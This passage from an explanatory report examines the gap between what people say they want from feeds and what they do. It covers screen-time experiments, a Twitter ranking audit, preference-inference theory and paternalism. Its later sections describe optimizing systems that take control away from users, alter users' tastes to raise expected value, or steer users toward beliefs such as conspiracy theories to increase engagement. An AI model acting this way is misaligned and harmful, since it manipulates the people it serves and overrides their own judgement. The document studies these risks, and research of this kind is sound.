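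Participants did little to plan around a habit they knew about. They correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect, and they learned three weeks beforehand whether they would receive them. Someone who took full account of her habits would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. The participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for such a person.

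People who use an app more than they would like may still be better off having it. Participants who received the payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they concentrated better and were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost about $20 billion a year across the United States. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms generate between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value for their users.

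### Which parts of an app people regret

Total screen time is not enough to identify what caused the overuse. Participants in the experiment would ideally have cut their Facebook use by 22% on average, but they did not want to change their use of email, news or maps, and they wanted slightly more music and podcasts. Even a single app combines features that serve very different purposes. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would choose in advance from features that they use in the moment but would rather not have. Both kinds can increase time spent, and Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell them apart.

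In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) studied this for individual app features. They followed 29 Android users for a week, logging which parts of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk each person used and asking whether they regretted it, then interviewed them afterwards. Participants judged a feature by what they had gained from it and by what they could have gained by putting the phone down. The second consideration corresponds to the outside option in the session model.

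Regret differed between features of the same app. Feeds of posts from accounts that people follow encouraged habitual checking, and they soon ran out of anything rewarding. Recommendations placed next to a feature that people were using distracted them from what they were doing. For example, someone who opened Instagram to search for something might see suggested posts beside the search function and start browsing those. Recommended short items, such as Facebook's videos, encouraged people to watch "just a bit more" until they had watched for a long time. This last pattern is the closest to moreishness, because each item takes so little time that there is never an obvious moment to stop.

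In *Using Screenshot Data to Examine the Phone Use People Regret*, Guo, Fu and colleagues followed 17 Android users for a week. At the end of each day, the participants reviewed screenshots of their phone use and marked the sessions they regretted. They most often regretted use they had not intended, and they regretted social media more than other kinds of phone use.

These studies help explain how people stay too long, but they are not useful for estimating how many do. Their samples are very small, and asking people about regret every day may lead them to notice more of it. Neither research team changed the features to see whether regret changed too. People may also regret using a feature because they turn to it when they are already bored or putting off work.

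### Films that people rented and left on the shelf

People's choices can also conflict with one another when they choose once in advance and again in the moment, and researchers can observe this without a survey. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) found such a conflict among customers of an online DVD rental company, who ordered films in advance, received them by post and decided at home which to watch. The study tracked customers' rentals and returns for four months, comparing "should" films, such as documentaries, with "want" films, such as action films.

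The same customers kept "should" films for longer than "want" films. If the first of two films they rented was more of a "should" film than the second, they were also more likely to return the second one first. Such reversals happened about 12% of the time, and renting the "should" film first raised that rate by about 1.3 percentage points. The effect is small but consistent with the bedtime example.

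This is evidence that people choose the wrong items, not that they watch for too long, since a film has an end. Customers have less reason to try to impress a researcher than they would in a survey, because renting a documentary uses up a place in their order. But returns are only an indirect record of viewing, and a customer may have been saving a demanding film for a free evening. The difference in holding times also shrank as customers gained experience with the service. That fits the researchers' explanation that people learn about their own weakness, though experienced customers may also have become better at guessing what they would be in the mood for.

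### Tweets that the algorithm chose and users did not want

Unlike a rental company, which sends only what its customers order, a feed chooses most of what its users see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's selection matched what its users said they wanted. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023.

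A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each participant, covering the page so that she didn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed. They then showed her all of these tweets in random order and asked about each one, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The comparison with recent tweets matters because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets even if no algorithm ranks her feed.

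The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards their writers' political opponents, by 0.24. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The table compares the two sets of tweets on anger and stated preference, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
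| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall to those they would have seen in chronological order, so the audit does not prove that people dislike what engagement ranking gives them. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones. The algorithm probably did a little better than chronological order on other subjects.

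The audit shows that a system designed to increase engagement chose political tweets that users did not want. It does not show the same person engaging with a tweet and then rejecting it, because it did not record whether participants would have clicked on or lingered over the tweets they rejected. For evidence of engagement, Milli and colleagues rely on Twitter's own experiments, which found that people spend more time on the service with the algorithm than without it. An algorithm can also choose unwanted tweets because it predicts a user's engagement badly, not because the user engages with them on impulse.

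The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating about twenty tweets in a row is tiring. The algorithm also influenced the baseline list of recent tweets, since people often follow accounts it has already shown them. This would probably make the two timelines more alike and the measured differences smaller.

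### Ranking the same tweets by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third timeline, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want it. They then took the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets she had rated, breaking ties at random.

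The timeline ranked by stated preference was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the reduction came from showing users fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards their own. Hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people a more pleasant feed that agrees with them more.

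This result also makes it less likely that users were merely giving respectable answers. If they had wanted to look fair-minded, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their friends, but they did not. Social desirability may still have affected some of their answers.

The Twitter result from Milli and colleagues also complicates the idea that people are biased on impulse but fair on reflection. They contrast it with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where groups were defined by race or religion. There, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. On Twitter, where the groups were political, ranking by stated preference showed people more of their own group. People may favor their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse, in which case a system that follows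 their considered preferences will also favor that side.

The conclusions are limited because the timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. So even a modest change in the ranking rule can alter the trade-off, though nobody actually used these timelines and the result may not hold in practice.

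### Experiments on live feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension made them more or less prominent. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

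In an earlier experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram over periods of up to three months. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, reports no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Piccardi and colleagues targeted one kind of post, while Guess and colleagues changed the ranking as a whole, which alters many things at once.

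Both experiments measured attitudes, and neither ranked posts by what users said they wanted, so they don't test whether people would prefer a feed built on their stated preferences after using it for a while. The null result counts against the common, stronger claim that engagement ranking must be changing people's politics because it shows them hostile posts, but a feed can show people posts they don't want without changing their opinions.

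### One minute of scrolling and ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what American social media users aged 18 to 24 did in a feed with what they said they wanted from one. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, and could react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

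The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but they did not engage with the reliable posts more. The inconsistency is in which posts they chose, since the one-minute timer prevented them from overstaying.

However, the researchers chose these people because they showed a gap. They excluded four others who did not, because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap rather than how common it is. They also defined the gap loosely, so that a participant qualified if she engaged with a low-quality post of a type to which she had given one coin or none. An even split of ten coins among eight posts would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone who wanted nearly equal amounts of everything could qualify with a single like. Participants also scrolled against a clock, which may have made them react more hastily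 than they would at home.

Kim and colleagues then interviewed the participants, who each chose one of three fictional users and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. These feeds had less in common with a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds favored trustworthy sources and contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking. That contrasts with the Twitter audit, where ranking by stated preference removed tweets from the other side.

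The difference may come from the questions. The researchers used fictional users partly so that participants would not have to defend their own tastes and would feel less pressure to give respectable answers. But someone designing a feed for a stranger, such as a young voter, may think about what that person ought to see, whereas a Twitter user rating a tweet is thinking about what she wants to see. The participants valued balance and accuracy most often, and few mentioned entertainment. People who open an app to relax would probably rank those values differently.

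Four of the 20 people produced feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they approached the task as a company that wants to keep its users would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable. A person's choices can therefore conflict with her values because she lacks information, which better self-control would not fix.

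### Listed interests and clicked articles

Large logs avoid the artificial setting but have other difficulties. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined records from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. Users list the news categories that interest them. Park compared these interests with the articles users opened, for the 698 users who had both a profile and recorded clicks.

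The category that a user clicked most was among her listed interests in 77% of cases. Some matches would occur by chance, since many people list the same popular categories. Park therefore repeated the comparison, replacing each user's list once with another user's list and once with a random list of the same length, in which popular categories were more likely to appear.

| Measure | Own interests | Another user's interests | Random list |
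|---|---|---|---|
| Most-clicked category is on the list | 77.2% | 61.5% | 54.8% |
| Overlap between the list and the top clicked categories | 0.228 | 0.161 | 0.137 |

Overlap here means the number of categories that are both on the user's list and among her three most-clicked, divided by the number that are in either. Listed interests are informative, but much less so than one would think from the 77%. The app also stores how much weight each user gives to each category. Park found an average cosine similarity of 0.452 between these weights and the user's clicks, where 1 means the proportions are identical and 0 means they have no categories in common.

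A reader can score this low without ever clicking on anything outside her stated interests, so the low figure does not by itself show that people click on things they do not endorse. For example, a reader might have five equally strong interests but have so far opened articles from only one of them. Her cosine similarity would be 1/√5, or about 0.45, and her overlap would be one category out of five, or 0.2. These are almost exactly the average similarity and the median overlap that Park found.

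Sparse data of this kind account for part of the gap. The third of users whose clicks and interests differed most had a median of 2 clicks, compared with 8 for the third whose clicks and interests differed least. Average overlap rose from 0.23 among all users to 0.30 among those with at least five clicks. It hardly rose further among those with at least ten, so a lack of data is not the whole explanation.

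Context explains some of the rest. About 65% of clicks came from parts of the app that display headlines, where an important story can attract people who would never list its subject as an interest. Someone who does not care about weather news may still open an article about a storm heading for her town. Clicks from category pages, which readers enter because they want that subject, matched the profiles better. Interests can also be too broad or changeable for a short list, and a profile filled in months ago may be out of date. Park had only the current version of each profile and could not tell when a user had last changed it.

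The recommender may have had little influence on many of these choices. Of the clicks for which Park could check that day's recommendations, only 11.3% were on recommended articles, compared with the 9.1% expected by chance. The logs also show only that a reader opened an article, not how long they read, whether they were glad to have read it, or whether they had given in to a sensational headline or discovered a new interest.

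## Deciding which preference the system should serve

To act on such records, a service must infer what people want from what they do. Better data can help with that inference, but even if the service knew that a user wanted one thing in advance and another in the moment, someone would still have to decide which preference the system should serve.

### One record and three viewers

Suppose a woman tells a video app that she plans to watch for 10 minutes, and then watches for 30. At least three different people could have produced this record:

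- A contented viewer enjoyed the videos more than she expected, had nothing pressing to do and decided to carry on.
- An impulsive viewer still wanted to stop after 10 minutes, but each video pulled her into the next.
- A mistaken viewer wanted to learn how to fix a leaking tap and thought it would take 10 minutes. It took 30, and she would have planned for 30 if she had known.

The contented viewer would welcome more of the same, the impulsive viewer needs help to stop, and the mistaken viewer needs a better estimate of how long the tap repair takes. A service that ranks by time spent treats all three as contented. If it instead treated every broken plan as a failure of self-control, it would interrupt the mistaken viewer partway through repairing the tap.

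This app has more information than most, because the viewer told it her plan. It could also use what she watched, since half an hour of plumbing videos suggests a repair that took longer than planned. But that conclusion depends on an assumption about why people watch plumbing videos, and the assumption did not come from her viewing time.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which is the rule that turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

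Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Someone who watches videos for 30 minutes may be perfectly rational and want 30 minutes, or she may want 10 and always watch for three times as long as she wants. She may even want never to see another video but have no control over what she does.

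Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Surveys have the same problem, because answering a question is also something she does, and treating her answer as honest assumes something about how her answers relate to what she wants. This problem is more fundamental than the one in the session model, where moreishness and span affect session length in the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues had already assumed how the two systems divide control, and lacked only some facts about the content.

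Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. By that measure, three useless explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants whatever she does at each moment, and always takes the action she wants most.
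- She wants to avoid whatever she does, and always takes the action she wants least.

Each of these programs needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. A believable explanation must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, so it will probably be longer. The explanation that she wants whatever she does is the revealed-preference assumption in its purest form. Someone who chose the shortest explanation of a user's behaviour could therefore end up with the assumption that causes the trouble in engagement ranking.

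Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he will probably lose. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She would make the same call in either case, even though the goals are opposite.

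The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the believable explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that believable explanations are longer in ordinary languages, and they support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are. They do not conclude that people's wants are unknowable. People judge one another's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Engineers who build a recommender will also make normative assumptions, and it is better to state them and check how much depends on them.

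### Assuming a particular bias

One approach is to assume in advance which kinds of error people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and may discount the future as in the bedtime example, either naively or with foresight. Its program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given what the person did.

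In their main example, someone walking through a small town for a meal can eat at a vegetarian cafe or a donut store, and the shortest route to the cafe passes the donut store. A naive person who prefers the cafe takes this route, is tempted on the way and eats donuts. A sophisticated person with the same preference foresees the temptation and takes a longer route.

Evans and colleagues gave their program data on three trips by the same person, who ate donuts on two of them and took the long route to the cafe on the other. A count of her meals suggests that she prefers donuts, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because the detour makes little sense for someone who would rather have donuts. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she prefers donuts and had to treat her trip to the cafe as random.

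This is modest confidence, and human judges were no surer. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that she preferred the cafe, which is hard to tell from an even split. When judges had seen her choose the cafe before and knew that she was well informed, they rated temptation as the most plausible reason for the donuts. Without that background, more common explanations were a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that there was a nearer donut store. The impulsive viewer and the mistaken viewer are also hard to tell apart without such background.

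On a video app, the equivalent of the detour is anything a person does to keep herself from watching, such as setting a time limit, deleting the app or leaving her phone in another room. These actions are much more informative than another hour of viewing, but most happen outside the app, so it does not record them. How long she takes to come back may also be informative, but only under further assumptions about which part of her decides to return.

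Knowing the general form of a person's bias is not always enough to identify what is best for her. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount the future in ways that make them inconsistent, their behaviour generally does not reveal enough about their rewards to identify their best course of action. This is compatible with the restaurant result, because Evans and colleagues started with a short list of possible people and arrived at a probability that depended on that list.

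### A model with only one solution

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, make stronger assumptions and get a definite answer. In their model, a person chooses one option from a menu. With probability α, her deliberate system is in control and picks the option she ranks highest. Otherwise her automatic system picks at random, in proportion to a weight w that reflects how noticeable or familiar each option is. So the chance that she picks option x is

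α × (1 if x is the best option on the menu, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × w(x) ÷ (total weight of the menu)

They prove that if a person's choices fit this model, they fit only one combination of α, ranking and weights. One of their numerical examples shows how an analyst can recover that combination. The options in the example are abstract, but suppose one is a lecture and three are comedy clips.

| Menu | Chance of the lecture | Chance of each clip |
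|---|---|---|
| Lecture and one clip | 40% | 60% |
| Lecture and two clips | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Lecture and three clips | 28% | 24% |

With one or two clips on the menu, she chooses the lecture less often than any given clip, so an analyst who only counted her choices would wrongly conclude that she likes it least. The ratio of lecture choices to choices of a given clip rises from 0.67 to 0.92 when a second clip joins the menu. If she always chose in proportion to fixed weights, that ratio would stay the same. In the model, it rises because she always has a 20% chance of deliberating and picking the lecture, while the second clip reduces the first one's share of the remaining 80%. The lecture is therefore her best option, though its weight is 0.1 and each clip's is 0.3. From the smaller menus alone, the analyst can then predict that the lecture becomes her most frequent choice in the last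 row.

Masatlioglu and Vu's result differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's only because they fix the form of the planner, assuming that the deliberate system never makes a mistake and that the automatic system follows one simple rule. Their five axioms let a researcher check whether choices have the pattern that these assumptions imply. For example, adding an option to a menu must reduce the chance of choosing each of the others. The model also predicted one set of choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models did. A good fit supports the formula, but it does not show that the ranking inside it is what the person wants. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes someone who sometimes follows a ranking recommended by another party. On a platform, the option that an analyst identifies as "best" could therefore be the one that the platform put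 first.

The model also needs a lot of data. The analyst must know how often the person chooses each option from every possible pair and group of three. For 10 videos that means 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and for 100 videos it means 4,950 and 161,700. The person must choose from each of these repeatedly. Combining the choices of many users would make this easier, but differences between people could then look like conflict within one person. Users of a feed also decide when to stop, and because they can always leave, the service never observes a menu without that option. The model is therefore better suited to small experiments about which item people want than to the logs of an endless feed.

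### The long-run self

Suppose the problem of inference is solved and everyone agrees on the facts. At noon, a woman decides to watch a 40-minute lecture that evening. By nine o'clock she is tired, and she watches 40 minutes of comedy instead. She doesn't watch for longer than she had planned, and the next morning she is glad she chose the comedy. Should a service meant to serve her well have encouraged the lecture or the comedy?

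Kleinberg and colleagues take the perspective of the long-run self, treating system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences and system 1's impulses as obstacles to them. This view is persuasive when someone stays too long, because only system 2 compares the whole visit with the rest of the evening.

The tired woman's case is harder because her long-run preferences seem to conflict. She chose the lecture at noon, but the next morning she approved of having watched the comedy. The session model cannot represent this conflict because it gives each kind of content a single average value to system 2. If the service should follow her plan, the comedy was a lapse and the service should have encouraged the lecture. If it should follow her judgement the next morning, tiredness was a good reason to change the plan. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against assuming that everything that appeals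 to system 1 makes people worse off, so their view does not require the service to enforce the plan, but it does require someone to decide when to consult a user's long-run preferences.

### Choices that do not conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) sets out an approach to welfare economics that doesn't favor one of a person's conflicting selves over the others. It counts one option as better for her than another if she never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances. If her choice depends on the time of day or on how the options are presented, the evidence conflicts and the approach doesn't rank them.

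Suppose the service could also show the woman political quarrels, and that she would rank the three options as follows.

| Time | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Lecture | Comedy | Quarrels |
| Nine in the evening | Comedy | Quarrels | Lecture |

She prefers comedy to quarrels both in advance and in the moment, so replacing quarrels with comedy in her feed would make her better off. Her choices conflict on whether the lecture is better than either. The approach therefore supports one useful change to the feed but doesn't settle whether to show her the lecture. A service could use the approach only if it observed choices made in advance, such as saved videos, as well as choices made in the moment. If the two often conflict, the approach will leave many decisions unsettled.

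To reach more verdicts, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the woman thought the lecture was a ten-minute talk, her choice at noon should not count. But it is less clear how to treat tiredness. One analyst might set aside her evening choice because tired people think less carefully, while another might set aside her noon choice because rested people forget what it is like to be tired. They would still disagree about which choice should have authority, because they disagree about which one was a mistake.

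### The objection to an inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, reject the search for true preferences. They argue that behavioural economists often model a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. The economists then try to remove the distortions to recover the agent's preferences. But psychology gives no reason to believe that a consistent set of preferences would remain. If someone takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there, she hasn't necessarily made a reasoning error. There may be no fact about which she really prefers.

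*The Community of Advantage* (Sugden, 2018) proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want. On this view, if a woman wants to watch a lecture when asked at noon but wants comedy at nine, both preferences are her own. A service would treat her well by offering both, but not by hiding the comedy to protect her earlier plan.

The objection is a useful warning against calling any statistical estimate a user's "true" preference, but it helps less with ranking a feed. If a user can search for any video, every ordering of the feed leaves her with almost the same opportunities, yet the order strongly affects what she watches. Some people also want fewer options. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants were willing to give up money to keep limits on their own apps, so a service that refused to offer limits would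 deny them something they wanted. Respecting a user's choices does not by itself settle whether to enforce a limit she chose or let her break it when she later wants to.

### Regretting too much restraint

People sometimes regret being too restrained, although discussions of self-control usually assume that they regret giving in. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, call this excessive restraint hyperopia, or long-sightedness. They found that regret about choosing work over pleasure grows over time. Their explanation is that guilt about indulgence fades, while the feeling of having missed out on life's pleasures becomes stronger.

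If the tired woman had made herself watch the lecture, she might have been proud the next morning and sorry years later that she had spent so many evenings that way. A survey that asks about regret right after a session reaches people when their guilt is strongest, so it may make leisure look worse than it will seem to them later. The long-run self may therefore be too strict, and its judgment depends on how long after the choice people are asked.

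However, this finding does not justify endless feeds. The pleasures people regret missing many years later are probably more memorable than an evening of comedy clips, and hours on a phone may be one reason they missed those pleasures. Distant memory is also biased, because someone who regrets giving up a holiday for work may have forgotten what the work made possible.

A cautious designer could act against what a user does in the moment only when the user's earlier plan and later judgement both oppose it. The impulsive viewer planned to watch for 10 minutes, watched for 30 and wished she had stopped, so the service has good grounds to help her stop next time. The tired woman approved of her change of plan, so the service should not intervene. This rule avoids assuming that every plan is wise or every impulse harmful, but it requires asking people twice, and it can still fail if unreasonable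 guilt about enjoying themselves shapes both answers.

### Acting for someone's own good

Even this cautious rule can lead to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. A service cannot avoid influencing its users, because a feed has to put something first and no order is neutral. The objection to paternalism therefore depends on whose judgement the order reflects and how easily the user can reject it. A time limit that she set herself enforces her own decision. Putting a lecture at the top of the feed, with comedy one tap away, steers her but still lets her choose comedy. Removing comedy after nine o'clock replaces her judgement with the operator's.

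A system can also withhold a recommendation. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose rules for recommending places to visit, where a disappointed user cannot recover the cost of the trip. One rule allows a recommendation only if the user is sufficiently likely to gain at least as much as the trip costs her. Another allows it only if she is not expected to lose much compared with her own best alternative. If nothing qualifies, the system either suggests something safer or leaves the choice to her. If a rule required a 70% chance of benefit, a service would not recommend the lecture to a tired person when it estimated a 50% chance that the lecture would be worth her time. Uğurel and Yabe designed the rules for testing on simulated travellers, and the system still needs an estimate of what each user values. But it makes fewer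 recommendations when it is uncertain about her preferences, whereas an ordinary ranking always puts something first.

Attempts to reduce use can also increase it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a higher ranking to short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to sleep. In a randomised experiment, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the week it ran. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

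Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. When these users responded to the reminders, the algorithm learned to show them more of it, which Luo and colleagues describe as correcting the system's mistaken beliefs about users' true preferences. The experiment gives strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but compulsive use would explain the increase equally well. The algorithm would learn the same thing from someone who keeps watching celebrities at 3 a.m. whether she is glad to have found them or unable to put down her phone.

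Greater confidence in a user's preferences can make a system more intrusive. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person does not act perfectly on her own goals, a machine that maximises those goals does better by taking control away from her. A service that treated the woman's wish for the lecture as certain would score best by preventing her from watching anything else. They note that their mathematics does not yet represent self-determination. A designer who values people's freedom to choose must include it as a separate goal, because a more accurate estimate of what they want will not protect it.

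A machine that is uncertain which tastes reflect what the woman really wants can have a different reason to change them. Suppose it can satisfy her present tastes only to a level of 10 out of 100. It could instead give her new tastes that it can satisfy completely, an outcome that scores 100 by the new tastes but only 1 by her present ones. If it assigns a 10% probability to the new tastes being what she really wants, the expected value of changing her tastes is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, which is more than the 10 from leaving them alone.

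### Preferences that the feed has changed

A recommender can change what people like without planning anything so drastic. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because there is more content for them. A system that maximises long-term engagement therefore gains by moving users towards those tastes. Ordinary engagement figures would not reveal the problem, because users would happily engage with what they had come to like.

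Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected to see. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next response, with one that planned for long-term engagement. They also trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users away from both their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The table shows how well each recommender's selections scored by three standards.

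| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best when judged by users' final preferences, which it had helped to create. Its selections had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the score for current preferences by about 30%, enough for a commercial service to notice. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. The model's scores were often inaccurate, but they were still higher for the recommender with the penalty than for the one without.

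They built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from changing its users, so it cannot show how often this happens on real services. Their method also assumes that the system has a correct model of how choices follow from preferences, and they use "preference" to mean whatever drives a person's choices at the moment. The penalty protects users from being changed by the system, so if someone arrives with a weakness for quarrels, it will help to preserve that weakness.

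Later work suggests that no simple rule can determine which preferences to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. If the system judges each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time, the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one scores 100, for a total of 800 over ten videos. The system therefore does best by turning him into a believer. Judging everything by his initial preferences avoids this, unless Bob is already a believer when he starts using the system. In that case, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and have no incentive to help him change.

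The mathematics would be the same if the videos were lectures on a subject that Bob now finds dull but would come to love. Many people would approve of that influence, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences the system should serve. Each way either encourages influence that people might object to or is so cautious that the system's best choice is often to do nothing. They still hope to find acceptable compromises, because people help friends whose wishes change without a complete theory of how to do so.

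This affects how much weight the tired woman's satisfaction should carry. After one evening of comedy, her judgement the next morning is good evidence of whether it suited her. After a year in which the feed put comedy first every evening, she may have stopped planning to watch lectures, and her satisfaction would partly reflect tastes the service had shaped. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting such influence without deciding which changes are good. A designer would estimate how her preferences would develop under some baseline, then cap how far they could depart from it in total and how much they could change in any single step. This would slow her drift away from lectures, but it would equally slow a feed that was helping her discover a lasting interest in them. The result also depends on which baseline the designer chooses.

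People also need some outside influence to find out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) analyses how the pattern of a person's experiences affects what she can learn about her own preferences. She learns most when she tries things separately, and much less when they always come together. If a service offers the woman lectures only late in the evening, she cannot tell whether she dislikes lectures or is just too tired for them, and the service cannot tell from her viewing record either. Both would learn more if it offered her a lecture on a free Saturday morning than from another month of evening lectures.

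## Testing what longer sessions mean

A service can test whether longer sessions are good for its users without settling every question about whose judgement should count. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest supplementing session records with a little other information, such as survey answers or a count of who still visits. An operator gets too few survey answers to judge every change by them, but they can help it learn what kind of content manifold it is on, and therefore how far to trust engagement.

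The simplest check compares the change in session length with the change in survey answers in each A/B test the operator has already run. If the versions with longer sessions tended to have less satisfied users, the operator should rely less on engagement. If length and satisfaction usually rose together, engagement is a reasonable guide for similar changes. The operator has to repeat the check as the feed changes, because the relationship can reverse.

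### Intended time and actual time

To measure moreishness, the operator can ask a sample of users how long they want to stay and compare the average answer with how long they do stay. In the session model, a user with span q and moreishness p wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and takes another p/(1 − p) on impulse. If users want 10 items on average and consume 14, then 1/(1 − q) is 10 and p/(1 − p) is 4, so q is 0.9 and p is 0.8. The operator could not have determined these values from session lengths alone, since a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.9 would also give an average of 14 items.

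The comparison must use averages, because the user in the model does not know in advance when her interest will run out. Even with no moreishness, she would stay longer than usual on some days and leave early on others. An operator that counted only the longer sessions would wrongly infer moreishness.

The wording of the question also matters. A user who knows her weakness may want 10 items but expect to consume 14, so asking how long she expects to stay would reveal no gap between her answer and her behavior. Participants in the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues predicted their use accurately, yet many wanted to reduce it.

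Asking after the session avoids interrupting it but relies on memory. *Before You Scroll Again* asked 21 people whether they had spent less or more time than they intended, on a scale from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). Over 1,445 sessions the average answer was 4.19, just above the midpoint. When the researchers predicted regret from both duration and this gap between intended and actual time, the coefficient for duration fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the coefficient for the gap fell only from 0.76 to 0.72. However, participants reported the gap and their regret in the same short survey. People who regret a session may conclude that they stayed longer than they meant to, which would make the gap look like a better predictor than it is.

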